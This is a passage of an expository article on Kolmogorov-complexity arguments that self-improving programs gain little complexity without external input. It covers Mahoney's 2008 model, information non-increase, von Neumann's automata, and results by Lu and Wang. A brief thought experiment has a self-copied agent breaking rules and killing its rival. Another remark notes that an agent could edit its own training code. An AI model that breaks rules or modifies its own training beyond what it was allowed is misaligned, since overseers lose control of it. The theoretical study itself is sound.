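# Kolmogorov-complexity arguments that self-improving programs gain little without external input

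## What the argument claims and the ideas it uses

In recursive self-improvement, an AI program designs a better program to replace it, the replacement designs a better one again, and the gains build on one another. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines than people can would set off an "intelligence explosion" of this kind. Several writers have since tried to prove that the process cannot go far without external input. They use algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This length is called the object's Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrey Kolmogorov, who published the idea in 1965. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin reached it independently.

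1. Without external input, a program can write only a successor that is hardly more complex than the program itself.
2. A more capable program must be more complex.
3. So a program without external input cannot make itself much more capable.

A successor is a program that an earlier program writes to take its place. Capability is how well a program performs stated tasks within stated limits on time and memory.

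The argument was circulating by June 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) gave several reasons to doubt recursive self-improvement, including that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. The Twitter user @atroyn later set out the full argument in a thread reproduced in the critical post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*. @atroyn argued that intelligence is the ability to predict the world, that better prediction requires a more complex program, and that no program can output a successor more complex than itself.

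Two further claims often accompany the argument. The first is that a program without input learns nothing new about the world, however long it runs. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make a recent version of this claim in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, using a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something outside them. The second is that a program cannot prove its successor better than itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces this to Löb's theorem. By that theorem, a sufficiently expressive formal system (a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check) cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent.

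Step 1 is a theorem once "hardly" has an exact meaning, roughly because "run the parent and take what it prints" is already a short description of the successor. Step 2 fails in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that adding random bits to a program raises its complexity without improving its mathematics. A restricted form of step 2 is true for programs that predict sequences. Legg (2018) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

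### The length of the shortest program

Here, a program is a finite string of bits that a computer carries out. Theorists model the computer as a Turing machine, which has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can simulate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it and its input. General-purpose programming languages have the same computational power.

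The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) counts any data the program reads towards this length. Otherwise, a short program that copies its input would make every string simple.

The instruction "print 01, 500,000 times" produces a string of a million alternating bits. The number 500,000 takes only 19 bits to write, so the whole program needs perhaps a few hundred. A program can print the results of a million fair coin flips by containing them, which takes slightly more than a million bits, and almost certainly no much shorter program exists. The first million binary digits of π look like coin flips, but their complexity is tiny because a short program computes them.

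K also doesn't measure how many parts something has. A program of a few lines can print a pattern with billions of interacting parts, and the pattern's K is no greater than the program's length. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes John von Neumann's view that an automaton below a minimum number of parts builds only simpler automata, while one above it can build others as complicated as itself or more so. If complication means the number of parts, a successor can be more complicated than its maker without limit.

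K seems to depend on the programming language, and it does, but only by a fixed amount. Suppose the shortest Java program for x has 5,000 bits, and someone insists on using Lisp. That person can write a Java translator in Lisp and attach the Java program to it. Hence

K_Lisp(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + (length of the translator),

and the same holds with the languages exchanged. The translator is the same whatever x may be. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares the trick to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that carries its own decompression program. Mathematicians therefore state results about K "up to a constant", meaning except for a fixed number of bits that depends on the language and not on the object described. There is a technical catch. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a machine that accepts only programs written out twice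 in a row. It is universal, and yet every complexity measured on it doubles. The theory has to fix a reference machine without that sort of waste, which Vitányi calls an optimal one.

"Hardly more complex" in step 1 means more complex by at most a constant of this kind. The constant can easily exceed the whole complexity of a ten-bit string, so saying that such a string has complexity 7 means very little. But a constant of several thousand bits is negligible for a program of several billion bits.

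### Why most strings do not compress

The claim about the coin flips follows from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the n-bit strings has a program that saves more than k bits. With k = 20, the chance that a million coin flips have a complexity below 999,980 is less than one in a million. Shen gives the example of a program that promises to compress every sufficiently long file to 90 percent of its size, which is impossible because there are too few short files for each long file to have its own.

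Counting also shows why step 1 needs the word "hardly". Mahoney's sentence is false if taken literally, and Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample on the mailing list a week later. His example was a machine that builds a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. Its descendants are infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original. So some machine in the line is no more complex than the original but builds one that is more complex than the original. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, conceded the example and gave the correct theorem, that the complexity of a program's output is at most the complexity of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant.

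### Why no program can compute K

K(x) cannot in general be found by running every program up to roughly the length of x and taking the length of the shortest one that prints x, because some programs run forever. At any given moment, a program that will never stop may look just like one that needs another year. Deciding whether a given program ever stops is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do it in general.

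Shen gives a proof that rules out every method of computing K, including that one. Suppose that some program computes K and is ten million bits long. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The second program would contain the first, the number one billion (30 bits) and a little connecting code, so it would be barely longer than ten million bits. Yet it would print a string that, by construction, no program of a billion bits or fewer can print. If the first program is longer, a higher threshold gives the same contradiction. Shen relates the proof to Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words" has exactly twelve words and so defines a number that supposedly cannot be defined in twelve words.

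A program can still approximate K(x) from above. Vitányi's procedure runs all the candidate programs for a limited number of steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. As the limit rises, this length falls until it equals K(x), but no general test shows when that has happened. Ordinary compression software gives a cruder upper bound. Shen proves that no program can produce arbitrarily large correct lower bounds. The theorems still hold, because they compare complexities without needing to know their values. However, anyone who applies them to an actual AI program is reasoning about a quantity that no general method can measure and that an estimate can exceed by any amount.

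### A program's text and the function it computes

A program is a string, so its text has a complexity. The program also computes a function from inputs to outputs, and its complexity can instead be measured as the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. Legg defines the complexity of a predictor this way. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) similarly defines the complexity of a set as that of the simplest program that decides what belongs to it, so even an infinite set can have a finite complexity.

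The complexity of a program's text can be much greater than the complexity of the function it computes. For example, a comment listing the results of a million coin flips adds about a million bits to the complexity of a chess program's text, but the program plays exactly as before because the computer skips comments. The function's complexity can exceed the text's by at most a fixed number of bits, because any description of the text becomes a description of the function once we add instructions to print the text and run it.

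Step 1 is about a program's text, since what a program prints is a string, while step 2 is about the function the program computes, since capability depends on what a program does. The upper bound survives this switch because a limit on the complexity of the successor's text also limits the complexity of its function, up to a constant. However, it is a mistake to treat the size of a program's file, compressed or not, as evidence of how much the program can do.

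### Self-improvement and external input

A program can rewrite its own code without improving, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Yampolskiy calls this self-modification. He uses "self-improvement" only for changes that raise performance, and "recursive self-improvement" only for programs that also become better at improving themselves. By these definitions, a program that buys more memory has not recursively improved itself, but one that designs a faster type of memory may have.

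Improvement can only be judged against a standard. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines "better" as better according to some evaluator, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. In nearly all the work it covers, a fixed evaluator outside the system judges the improvement. Mahoney's definition of self-improvement was much stricter, excluding both outside information and selection by an outside test of fitness. In a September 2008 message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney listed machine learning, human education and evolution as things that did not qualify. Most of what researchers now call self-improvement would not meet that definition, and the three-step argument does not apply to it directly.

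External input consists of the bits that reach a program after it starts and that its own code does not determine. Everything present at the start belongs to the program, including data; Mahoney and Denis agreed that no principled line separates code from data. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may contain a great deal of information from human text. If the model is then cut off from external input, the complexity its weights gained from that text is already part of the starting program, and step 1 allows the successor just as much complexity.

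It also matters where one draws the boundary of the system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the whole process of AI research as the system that improves, possibly including its human researchers. Such a system constantly takes in experimental results, and removing the humans would not make it a closed system. Zenil and colleagues make this point with an autonomous scientific agent that reads instruments and runs experiments. It may need almost no human labour and still receive evidence from outside.

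Sensor data, random bits and extra computing time can all look like help from outside, but they bear on the argument differently. Data from a camera or a thermometer raise the limit in step 1 by up to the complexity of the data. A thousand pass-or-fail verdicts from an outside test can add about a thousand bits at most, while a gigabyte of video could add as many as eight billion. Such bits also concern the world. The usual measure is mutual algorithmic information, which Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, defines as

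I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

where K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair. Apart from a small correction, this is the number of bits by which knowing x shortens the shortest description of y. Temperature records from two neighbouring towns have a good deal of it.

Random bits raise the limit in step 1 just as far. A program that flips a coin a million times can write the results into its successor, which will almost certainly be about a million bits more complex. Coin flips therefore count as external input, but the output of a pseudo-random number generator does not, because the program's code determines it. Except by luck, though, the flips have almost no mutual information with the weather or anything else the program might need to find out. Leonid Levin's *Forbidden Information* gives the inequalities behind this, which cover computation as well as chance.

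Computing time adds no bits beyond the few needed to specify how long to run. K does not measure running time, so a program that prints x after a century counts the same as one of equal length that prints x at once. But Vitányi's procedure for approaching K(x) can give a better answer after a month than after a minute, even though its code is the same and it receives no input while it runs.

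## Why a program's output is hardly more complex than the program

The first step of the argument is a special case of the theorem that McCabe gave on the mailing list. Let x be any string, and let f be any procedure that a program can carry out on a string, such as sorting a list or running a piece of code. Then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that prints code for f, and c is a constant that depends on neither x nor f. Hutter (2007), in a guide also titled *Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls this property information non-increase. Processing can make a string much simpler, but it can add no more complexity than the procedure itself contains, give or take the constant.

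### The proof

Any program that prints f(x), however clumsy, puts a ceiling on K(f(x)), so the proof only has to produce one of the right length. Take the shortest program for x, which has K(x) bits, and the shortest program for the code of f, which has K(f) bits. Put one after the other, with a routine in front that does the following:

1. Run the program for x and store its output.
2. Run the program for f and store the code it prints.
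3. Run that code on x, print the result and halt.

The combined program prints f(x). Its length is K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is the length of the routine, which is the same for every x and f.

The routine has to detect where the program for x ends and the program for f begins. Hutter's definition of K counts as the program exactly the stretch of tape that the machine has read when it halts, so every program marks its own end. Under the older, "plain" definition, marking the boundary takes extra bits, but their number grows only with the logarithm of a program's length. For programs of a billion bits, that is some tens of bits.

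The inequality includes the term K(f) because a procedure can add complexity from its own code. A procedure that ignores its input and prints an encyclopedia can turn a blank page into something very complex, but only because its code already contains the encyclopedia. Shen's 2014 survey *Algorithmic information theory* says that an algorithm cannot create information, and that the amount by which it can raise complexity depends on how much information it contained to begin with.

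For a self-improving program, take x to be the text of the parent, P1, and let f be the procedure "run this text without input and return what it prints". This f is an interpreter for the programming language. It is the same for every parent, so its length joins the constant. If P1 prints the successor P2 and halts, then

K(P2) ≤ K(P1) + c.

The bound does not depend on how P1 writes P2, so it holds even if P1 tests a million drafts against one another before it prints anything.

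Suppose P1 has 10,000 bits, which is about 1,250 characters, or less than a page of code, and it prints a gigabyte of program code. The output has eight billion bits, 800,000 times as many as P1, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 10,000 + c. Ordinary compression software might still fail to shrink the file at all, just as it fails on the digits of π. There are 2 to the power of eight billion files of that size but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ programs of 10,000 bits or fewer, so hardly any of those files could be the output of such a short program.

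The bound does not stop a successor from being much simpler than its parent. A parent with a billion bits of irreplaceable data can print a successor of a few hundred bits, and the next generation's complexity is then at most a few hundred bits plus the constant. If the parent's text is gone, its descendants cannot recover what the successor left out, except for data that a short program could regenerate, which added little to the parent's complexity.

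### The machine with a model number

People often state the result without the constant. Mark Nuzzolilo did so in the message that de Blanc was answering, and *Complexity and Intelligence* makes a similar claim, that "no closed system can ever increase in Kolmogorov complexity", except in systems that contain a source of true randomness. De Blanc's line of machines is a counterexample to both statements. Each machine builds a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, and some machine in the line must build one more complex than itself.

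The theorem still holds, because it lets each generation add a constant amount of complexity, and the model number adds no more than that. But these additions might accumulate. If every generation could add 500 bits, a million generations could add 500 million, and with enough generations a program's complexity could grow without limit.

Complexity grows at most roughly logarithmically with the number of generations, because a description of generation n needs only the original program, a short loop that runs each program to obtain the next, and the number n. The original program and the loop take K(P1) bits plus a constant. By a bound that Hutter gives, n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, which is about 29 bits for a million generations and about 51 for a trillion. The same logarithm applies in Mahoney's later model of a self-improving program.

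In De Blanc's line, the extra bits only record how many steps have passed. Machine n differs from machine 1 only in its model number, which for most n takes about log n bits to describe. Most model numbers with about a thousand binary digits take about a thousand bits, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes only the few bits needed to write "two to the power of 1,000", so that machine is barely more complex than machine 1. The complexity of the copies rises and falls in this way for as long as the line runs, changing by at most a constant at each step.

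The bound does not force growth to stop, because log n has no ceiling. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) proves that decidability sets an absolute limit on the stable growth of complexity in computable dynamical systems, which are systems whose behaviour a program can calculate step by step. A system that evolves without end must therefore be undecidable, meaning that no program can settle in general which of its states are well-adapted. The paper describes one such system, which Chaitin first proposed. It also considers three measures of complexity that, unlike K, give random strings a low value. States that are complex by these measures can appear over time, but finding them again involves undecidable computations. Endless growth in a closed system is thus possible in principle, but the system's own rules give no general way to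 recognise good results.

### Parts that are more complex than the whole

Unlike ordinary measures of size, Kolmogorov complexity can be greater for a part than for the whole that contains it. For example, a program can print every string of eight billion bits by counting upwards. It needs a loop and the number eight billion, which takes 33 bits to write, so a few hundred bits should be enough. Its output contains every possible gigabyte file, including every program that fits into a gigabyte. Yet most of those files individually have a complexity close to eight billion bits.

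*Some non-conventional ideas about algorithmic complexity* argues that there are far more strings of up to N bits than programs as short as the one that lists them, so at least one string on the list must be more complex than the program. The paper's example of a complex item on a simple list is the collected works of the poet Giacomo Leopardi. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's observation that the set of all integers has a lower complexity than a typical integer. *Complexity and Intelligence* applies the idea to physics. A program for the laws of nature might need 500 bits and would generate the entire universe, while a program that generated only the Earth would also have to specify the Earth's location.

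A short program can list every string without breaking the non-increase bound, because the bound limits the complexity of everything the program prints, taken together. To pick one string out of the list, a further program would have to give the string's position. The list is in counting order, so that position, written in binary, is the string itself. Specifying a file's position therefore takes as many bits as writing the file out.

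A program without external input can therefore generate successors much more complex than itself, but it cannot select one and output it alone. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) describes a short program that runs all possible programs by dovetailing, which means taking turns among them so that a program that never halts does not block the rest. Its memory eventually contains programs that exceed its own complexity by any given amount. To print just one of them and halt, however, its code must include a rule for choosing that one, and a short rule gives the chosen program a short description.

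Searching does not let a program print anything much more complex than itself. A program could go through all the gigabyte files in order, apply a 10,000-bit test to each, and print the earliest file that passes. Nearly all of these files have a complexity of billions of bits. The file it prints has a complexity of at most about 10,000 bits plus a few hundred for the search, because "the earliest file that passes this test" describes it completely. The simulated evolution in *Complexity and Intelligence* works the same way. It runs through 10⁴⁴ organisms, roughly as many as have ever lived on Earth, and prints the highest scorer. The winner may look extremely intricate, but its complexity is at most that of the code for the tournament and its scoring rule, up to a constant.

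When people run a sealed program and choose which of its outputs to keep, their choices are external input, even if nobody types anything into the program. If a closed program prints 1,024 candidate successors and an engineer keeps one, the engineer's choice supplies up to ten bits that the program did not have. The limit on the successor's complexity rises by the same ten bits, plus a few to separate one candidate from the next.

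### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann was working on a puzzle that seems to conflict with the idea that a program's output is hardly more complex than the program. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. An automaton that builds another must contain both a description of the other and the means to build it, so one would expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. Yet living things have descended from much simpler ancestors.

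Von Neumann designed an automaton that floats among loose parts and assembles them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe its components in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. A constructor, A, builds any machine whose blueprint it receives. A copier, B, duplicates blueprints without interpreting them. A controller, C, has B copy the blueprint, has A build a machine from one copy, attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases the pair. If the blueprint describes A, B and C, they produce another complete automaton with its own blueprint. The machine doesn't need a description of its blueprint, because B copies the blueprint as a plain string of symbols. In *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, Rocha (2025) stresses this separation between the blueprint and the constructor, and notes that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had confused the two.

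A machine can build a bigger one if its blueprint includes a further device, D, that the machine lacks. Suppose A, B and C together have a million parts and D has ten thousand. The parent consists of A, B and C with a blueprint for all four devices. It builds a child that has A, B, C and D and the same blueprint, so the child has ten thousand more parts. Von Neumann held that automata can build something bigger than themselves once they exceed a minimum number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions.

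Von Neumann could not have had Kolmogorov complexity in mind, since he died in 1957, eight years before Kolmogorov's paper. Zhang and colleagues quote his description of complication as "the potentiality to do things". He admitted that he had no precise definition, and when he needed a measure he simply counted elementary parts. By that measure the child is more complicated than its parent. Its Kolmogorov complexity, however, is higher by at most a constant, because the parent's blueprint already included the added automaton D. If each generation added one more copy of D, the automaton would gain ten thousand parts every time, but after n generations its Kolmogorov complexity would have grown by only about log n bits. McCabe made the same point on the mailing list in 2008 by comparing one PC with a billion identical PCs. Describing the billion takes only about 30 bits more than describing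 the one, though they can obviously do far more.

Kolmogorov complexity itself can also rise along a line of von Neumann's automata. A random disturbance may alter the blueprint, and if the change falls in the part that describes D, the descendants inherit a modified D. Most such accidents do harm, but a few help, which is enough to start Darwinian evolution. Altering one square on a tape of ten million adds at most about 23 bits, the number needed to specify which square changed. These bits come from the disturbance, and random bits count as external input. Von Neumann's claim and the non-increase bound are therefore compatible. Without external input, a line can still gain parts and abilities, but its K hardly rises.

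### A threshold for language models

Zhang and colleagues propose that language models face a similar threshold. Because a program does not need to assemble physical parts, they replace self-reproduction with introspection, meaning a system's capacity to simulate its own operation. The mathematics starts from the quine, a program that prints its own source code. A quine stores a template of itself as data and has an instruction that inserts a copy of the template into itself, just as von Neumann's automaton has a blueprint and a device that copies it. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, generalises this construction. For any procedure f that always halts and turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does, so e acts as if it had access to its own text.

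They choose f so that it simulates a program for at most T steps, scores the result and rewrites the program based on the score. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that does this to itself. Its output is a modified program that can do the same, and so on. Their Introspection Threshold Conjecture is that, in this formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure. They add that the structure does not guarantee steady gains in performance, which depend on how good the scoring and rewriting are.

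The non-increase bound applies to these programs too, even though the paper shows that a program of this type can reach every possible source code through a finite series of modifications. A lemma in the same appendix shows how little this implies about growth in complexity. It uses a rewriting rule that replaces a stretch of the program, the payload, with the next string in order, so the line of successors eventually visits every payload. This is de Blanc's machine again, with payloads in place of model numbers. It reaches a typical payload of 300 bits only after about 2³⁰⁰ generations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and nothing in the rule makes it stop there. Carrying a full self-description also adds almost nothing to K. Zhang and colleagues note that it roughly doubles the size of whatever one adds to the program, since each new function has to appear in both the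 working body and the description, but a short instruction can generate the second copy from the first.

Zhang and colleagues suggest at one point that K could quantify von Neumann's threshold, as the length of the shortest self-reproducing automaton. But a program gets shorter when functions are moved into its surroundings, as they acknowledge when discussing where to draw the boundary of a self-referential system. Their own example of a quine is a line of Python with about fifty characters, and it is that short only because the Python interpreter supplies most of the functions it needs. In the introduction they are more cautious and do not assume that K provides a single threshold for language models, so they define the threshold by what a system can do with a description of itself.

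On that definition, they find no evidence that present models have crossed it. A deployed model is not known to have access to its own weights, which are orders of magnitude larger than the amount of text it can read at once. An agent built around a model may rewrite the surrounding code, as Gödel Agent does, but leave the model unchanged. In experiments they cite, models that revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds. Much of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and the results would look the same if the models were merely poor judges of their own work, a weakness the paper also documents.

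The point about the weights is weaker than it looks, because in Kolmogorov complexity a program that outputs the weights counts as a description of them. Zhang and colleagues allow that a self-description need not be a copy of every weight. If a training run is exactly repeatable, the training code, data and random seed (the number that fixes the run's pseudo-random choices) describe the weights completely. An agent that can open those files has a full description of its model without reading the weights. It can also edit the training code and run a copy of the model to see how it behaves.

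## Mahoney's model of a program that improves itself

In June 2008, Mahoney asked the SL4 list for a model of recursive self-improvement. He wanted a simulated environment whose agents raise their own intelligence, choosing their own changes and judging the results themselves. He gave reasons both to expect such a model and to doubt it. One reason to expect it was that evolution had produced brains that learn about a billion bits of knowledge from about ten million bits of genetic information, so he saw no barrier to people understanding their own code. (Most of the billion bits come from experience, which is external input, so the figures do not conflict with the non-increase bound.) In September, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, Mahoney (2008) reported that he still knew of no model that qualified. On 14 September he announced his own on SL4, a program he called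 "rather trivial", with a draft paper that tried to define self-improvement rigorously. Yampolskiy restates the paper's definitions.

### Goals, improvements and successors

A goal is a function G that assigns a real number, the score, to every natural number. Any string can be coded as a natural number, so G can score whatever a program prints. P(t) is the output of program P when it receives the number t as input and runs for at most t steps. If P has not halted by then, P(t) is 0.

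A program P has goal G at time t if its output scores higher on G at some later time and never scores lower than it does at t. So a program with a goal keeps improving without end as it gets more time. Intentions don't matter, so a program has the goal of printing large numbers if its outputs keep growing, even if nothing in its code mentions size. But a program that finds the best possible answer and stays there does not have the goal, because its score stops rising.

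Q improves on P with respect to G if both have goal G, Q scores higher than P at some time t, and P never overtakes Q after that. The last condition is the natural reading of a garbled passage in Yampolskiy's text, which as printed contradicts the second condition. The bound on complexity does not depend on the last condition.

An improving sequence is an infinite list of programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each improves on the one before. Mahoney reserved the input −1, which cannot be a time limit, as the instruction for a program to print its successor. P₁ is a recursively self-improving program if Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i and the sequence is improving.

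The simplest goal is the identity function, under which the score of a number is the number itself. Reddy (2020) uses it in *Artificial Superintelligence* when repeating Mahoney's definitions. Suppose P₁ prints t + 1 when it receives t, and prints its own text with the 1 changed to a 2 when it receives −1. Then P₂ prints t + 2, and Pₙ prints t + n. A program scores 0 when t is too small for it to finish, but from some t onwards its score rises steadily and Pₙ₊₁ always scores one point more than Pₙ. This is de Blanc's copying machine with the model number added to its output, and it meets every requirement.

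The requirements are therefore weak. Every generation in the example makes the same small change, and none is better than its parent at designing successors, which is the kind of improvement Yampolskiy means by "recursive". The total improvement may also be small even if it never ends. If a number n scores n/(n + 1) instead of n, the same programs still qualify, although no score ever reaches 1.

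### Forty bits for a billion generations

As with de Blanc's machines, the text of P₁, the number n and a short loop are enough to describe Pₙ. The loop now has to give each program the input −1, but that input is the same in every generation and adds only a constant. Hence

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c,

where the two logarithmic terms are the cost of specifying n. For a billion generations, log₂ n is about 29.9 and the other term about 9.8, so the line gains at most about 40 bits plus the constant.

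Yampolskiy gives the limit as O(log n), which leaves out K(P₁) because that term stays fixed while n grows. For a parent of several billion bits, the missing term is nearly all of the complexity. He also concludes that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. That follows if knowledge means algorithmic information, but the score can still grow enormously. Suppose each generation doubles the number it adds, so Pₙ prints t + 2ⁿ. Once t is large enough for the program to write the number out, the billionth program's score exceeds the first's by a number with about 300 million digits, while the bound on the billionth program's complexity is the same 40 bits plus a constant.

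Adding numbers may seem to take no intelligence, so consider a goal that gives a prime number its own value as a score and every other number zero. Suppose P₁ tests for primes by dividing each candidate by every number up to its square root. For a 100-digit number, this can take 10⁵⁰ divisions, more than any computer could carry out. Better tests take a fraction of a second, and the code for one fits on a page. A parent could find such a test by searching through short programs and proofs that they are correct. The successor would then reach far larger primes in the same time, and "the first test that this search finds" would still be a short description of what it had gained. So in Mahoney's model, a more capable program need not be more complex, and the limit on complexity does not limit the score.

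The logarithm does matter for some goals, such as when G counts how many digits at the start of the output match a record of coin flips. A score of a million then requires an output with a complexity of about a million bits. A short program without external input could reach that score only if the number of generations or the time limit were roughly two to the power of a million.

### Rewriting and running longer

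Denis objected to the model within a day, arguing in his message of 15 September that a program gains nothing from rewriting itself except the use of the memory cells that its own text occupies. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a pile of discs between pegs, has a recursive solution that keeps a list of pending moves. Someone who watches only the list might mistake it for a changing program, but the program that manages the list never changes. Mahoney accepted the point the next day, writing that under his definitions there was no difference between a program that rewrites itself and a simple program with a goal, whose output would score higher if it had more time.

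If a program can compute G, a single fixed program can replace the whole sequence of programs. It generates P₂, P₃ and their descendants, runs each on larger and larger inputs, scores the outputs, and prints the best one found when its time runs out. Given enough time, it matches any score that any generation reaches, without changing its own text. Rewriting can still save a lot of time, since a parent that adopts a faster prime test benefits from it in every later run. But the definitions do not distinguish such rewriting from ordinary computation.

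Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a more general result. Lu's agents may revise any part of themselves, including the parts that propose and judge revisions. They may also consult an outside resource, such as a database, which the theory treats as an idealised source of answers. If such an agent always halts with the right answer to a yes-or-no question about whole numbers, such as whether a number is prime, then a fixed program with the same resource can answer the question too. The proof stores the agent's entire state as data and simulates one step at a time. When the agent replaces its improver, the simulator reads the new one from the stored state. No amount of self-revision therefore lets a program solve the halting problem.

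Lu does not treat this as a limit on practical improvement. An agent with a slow method for answering some question about numbers can store the answers for 0, 1, 2 and so on as it works them out. The range of numbers for which it can answer quickly then grows as long as it runs, while the set of questions it can answer in principle stays the same.

External input also affects Lu's limit much less than it affects the non-increase bound. A gigabyte of outside data can raise that bound by billions of bits, but it adds nothing to the set of questions that programs can answer in principle, because a longer program could have contained the same gigabyte from the start. Lu infers as a corollary that storing a finite set of training answers in a program cannot by itself let it compute anything that was not already computable.

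### Finding a test for the child

Mahoney's informal idea of self-improvement was stricter than his definitions. In his reply to Denis, he wrote that the agents doing the improving must know the goal, know how to compute it, and be able to test themselves or their offspring against it. Books on how to write books might qualify, as might software that helps people write software. Human education did not qualify, because teachers and students have different goals. The sequence of number-printing programs meets his definitions but not this requirement. None of those programs computes a score, and the sequence improves only because its designer knew that adding one would help. Mahoney ended the message by asking how to state the requirement as a property of Turing machines.

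One of Mahoney's original reasons for doubt was that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. In a message of 20 June, he tried to get around this objection using problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes or finding a smaller program that prints a given snapshot of Wikipedia. He also considered having an agent make a randomly altered copy of itself and play chess against it, with the loser dying. But the copy might break the rules and kill its opponent after losing its queen. Even if it followed the rules, the agents would eventually solve chess and stop improving.

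Factoring has no such end point, because the numbers can always get larger. Mahoney objected that nobody had proved factoring to be hard. People believe it is hard because many have tried and failed, so an agent that succeeds may be only slightly more intelligent than they were. Even proving that a type of problem is hard in general would not be enough, because some instances can still be easy. The subset-sum problem, for example, asks for numbers in a given set that add up to zero. A set of positive numbers has no solution, and a set that contains both 5 and −5 has an obvious one. As Mahoney explained in September, an agent that sets puzzles must avoid such shortcuts, and cleverer opponents will find subtler ones. The agent must therefore get better at setting puzzles, although the contest rewards only skill at solving them.

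Mahoney's statement that no problems are provably hard was too strong. Chess generalised to boards of any size provably takes exponential time, though nobody knows a quick way to check a solution to it. A more important weakness is that a parent can recognise a better child without a proof of hardness. If the child factors 300-digit numbers in the time the parent needs for 200 digits, the parent can confirm this by multiplying the factors. A proof would be needed only to guarantee that the improvement never ends. Mahoney's definition of an improving sequence requires endless improvement, but an intelligence explosion could be dramatic and still end.

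A program without external input has a practical difficulty with such puzzles, because it has to choose the primes with a pseudo-random number generator. A child that inherits the generator and its starting value can regenerate the primes instead of factoring their product.

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) assumes a perfect test from the start. The model has a finite set of programs, each with fixed probabilities of writing each of the others. A program's score is the average number of steps the system needs to get from it to the best program, and the system keeps a new program only if its score is lower than the current one's. In Wang's example with four programs, the second writes the best program three times in four, so its score is 4/3. The third writes all four with equal probability. It would need four steps on average to reach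 the best program directly, but it can also go through the second, which reduces the average to 8/3. The score therefore takes into account whether a program leads to good programs, which Mahoney's definition does not require.

Wang simulated sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, about a million. The expected number of search steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, and such slow growth is favorable for self-improvement. Mahoney's logarithm measures something quite different, since it limits how many bits a line of programs can gain over many generations.

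However, the speed depends on the table of scores, and Wang notes that computing the table takes longer than going through every program to find the best. The table and the random choices are also external input to the programs being improved. To make the method practical, Wang suggests giving each program a design task whose result the system can evaluate. This raises Mahoney's problem of finding a suitable test again.

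Lu's results show where such tests can fail. In one example, a hidden rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number, and the answer is "yes" if the sum is odd. A learner asks a teacher about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and is told "no", "yes" and "yes". These answers fit both the rule that uses the last two digits and the rule that uses only the third digit from the end, but the two rules disagree about the number 1. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 would have identified the rule, but only because the learner already knew it was one of eight.

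Lu proves that no program can take any two programs that always halt and return a finite list of inputs guaranteed to expose any difference between them. Suppose such a program existed. Give it one program that always answers "no" and another that answers "yes" to t if some third program has stopped within t steps, and "no" otherwise. The two differ only if the third program eventually stops, so running them on the list would solve the halting problem. A parent that rewrites itself to run faster could use such a list to check that the new version gives the same answers as the old one. It can get this guarantee for particular kinds of program, or prove the two versions equivalent, but no finite set of tests will provide it for every possible rewrite.

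Learners can get weaker guarantees by using more of a teacher's answers. Lu simulated learners that had to decide when they no longer needed their teacher. In one condition, a tenth of the inputs came from the full range and the rest from a narrower set. Learners that stopped once their predictions settled down ended with an error rate above 2 percent in 193 of 600 trials. Learners that first had to pass a check on 252 fresh examples without a mistake never ended above 2 percent. They used about 1,000 of the teacher's answers per trial, while learners that knew in advance which questions to ask needed 12.

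### Requiring novelty at every step
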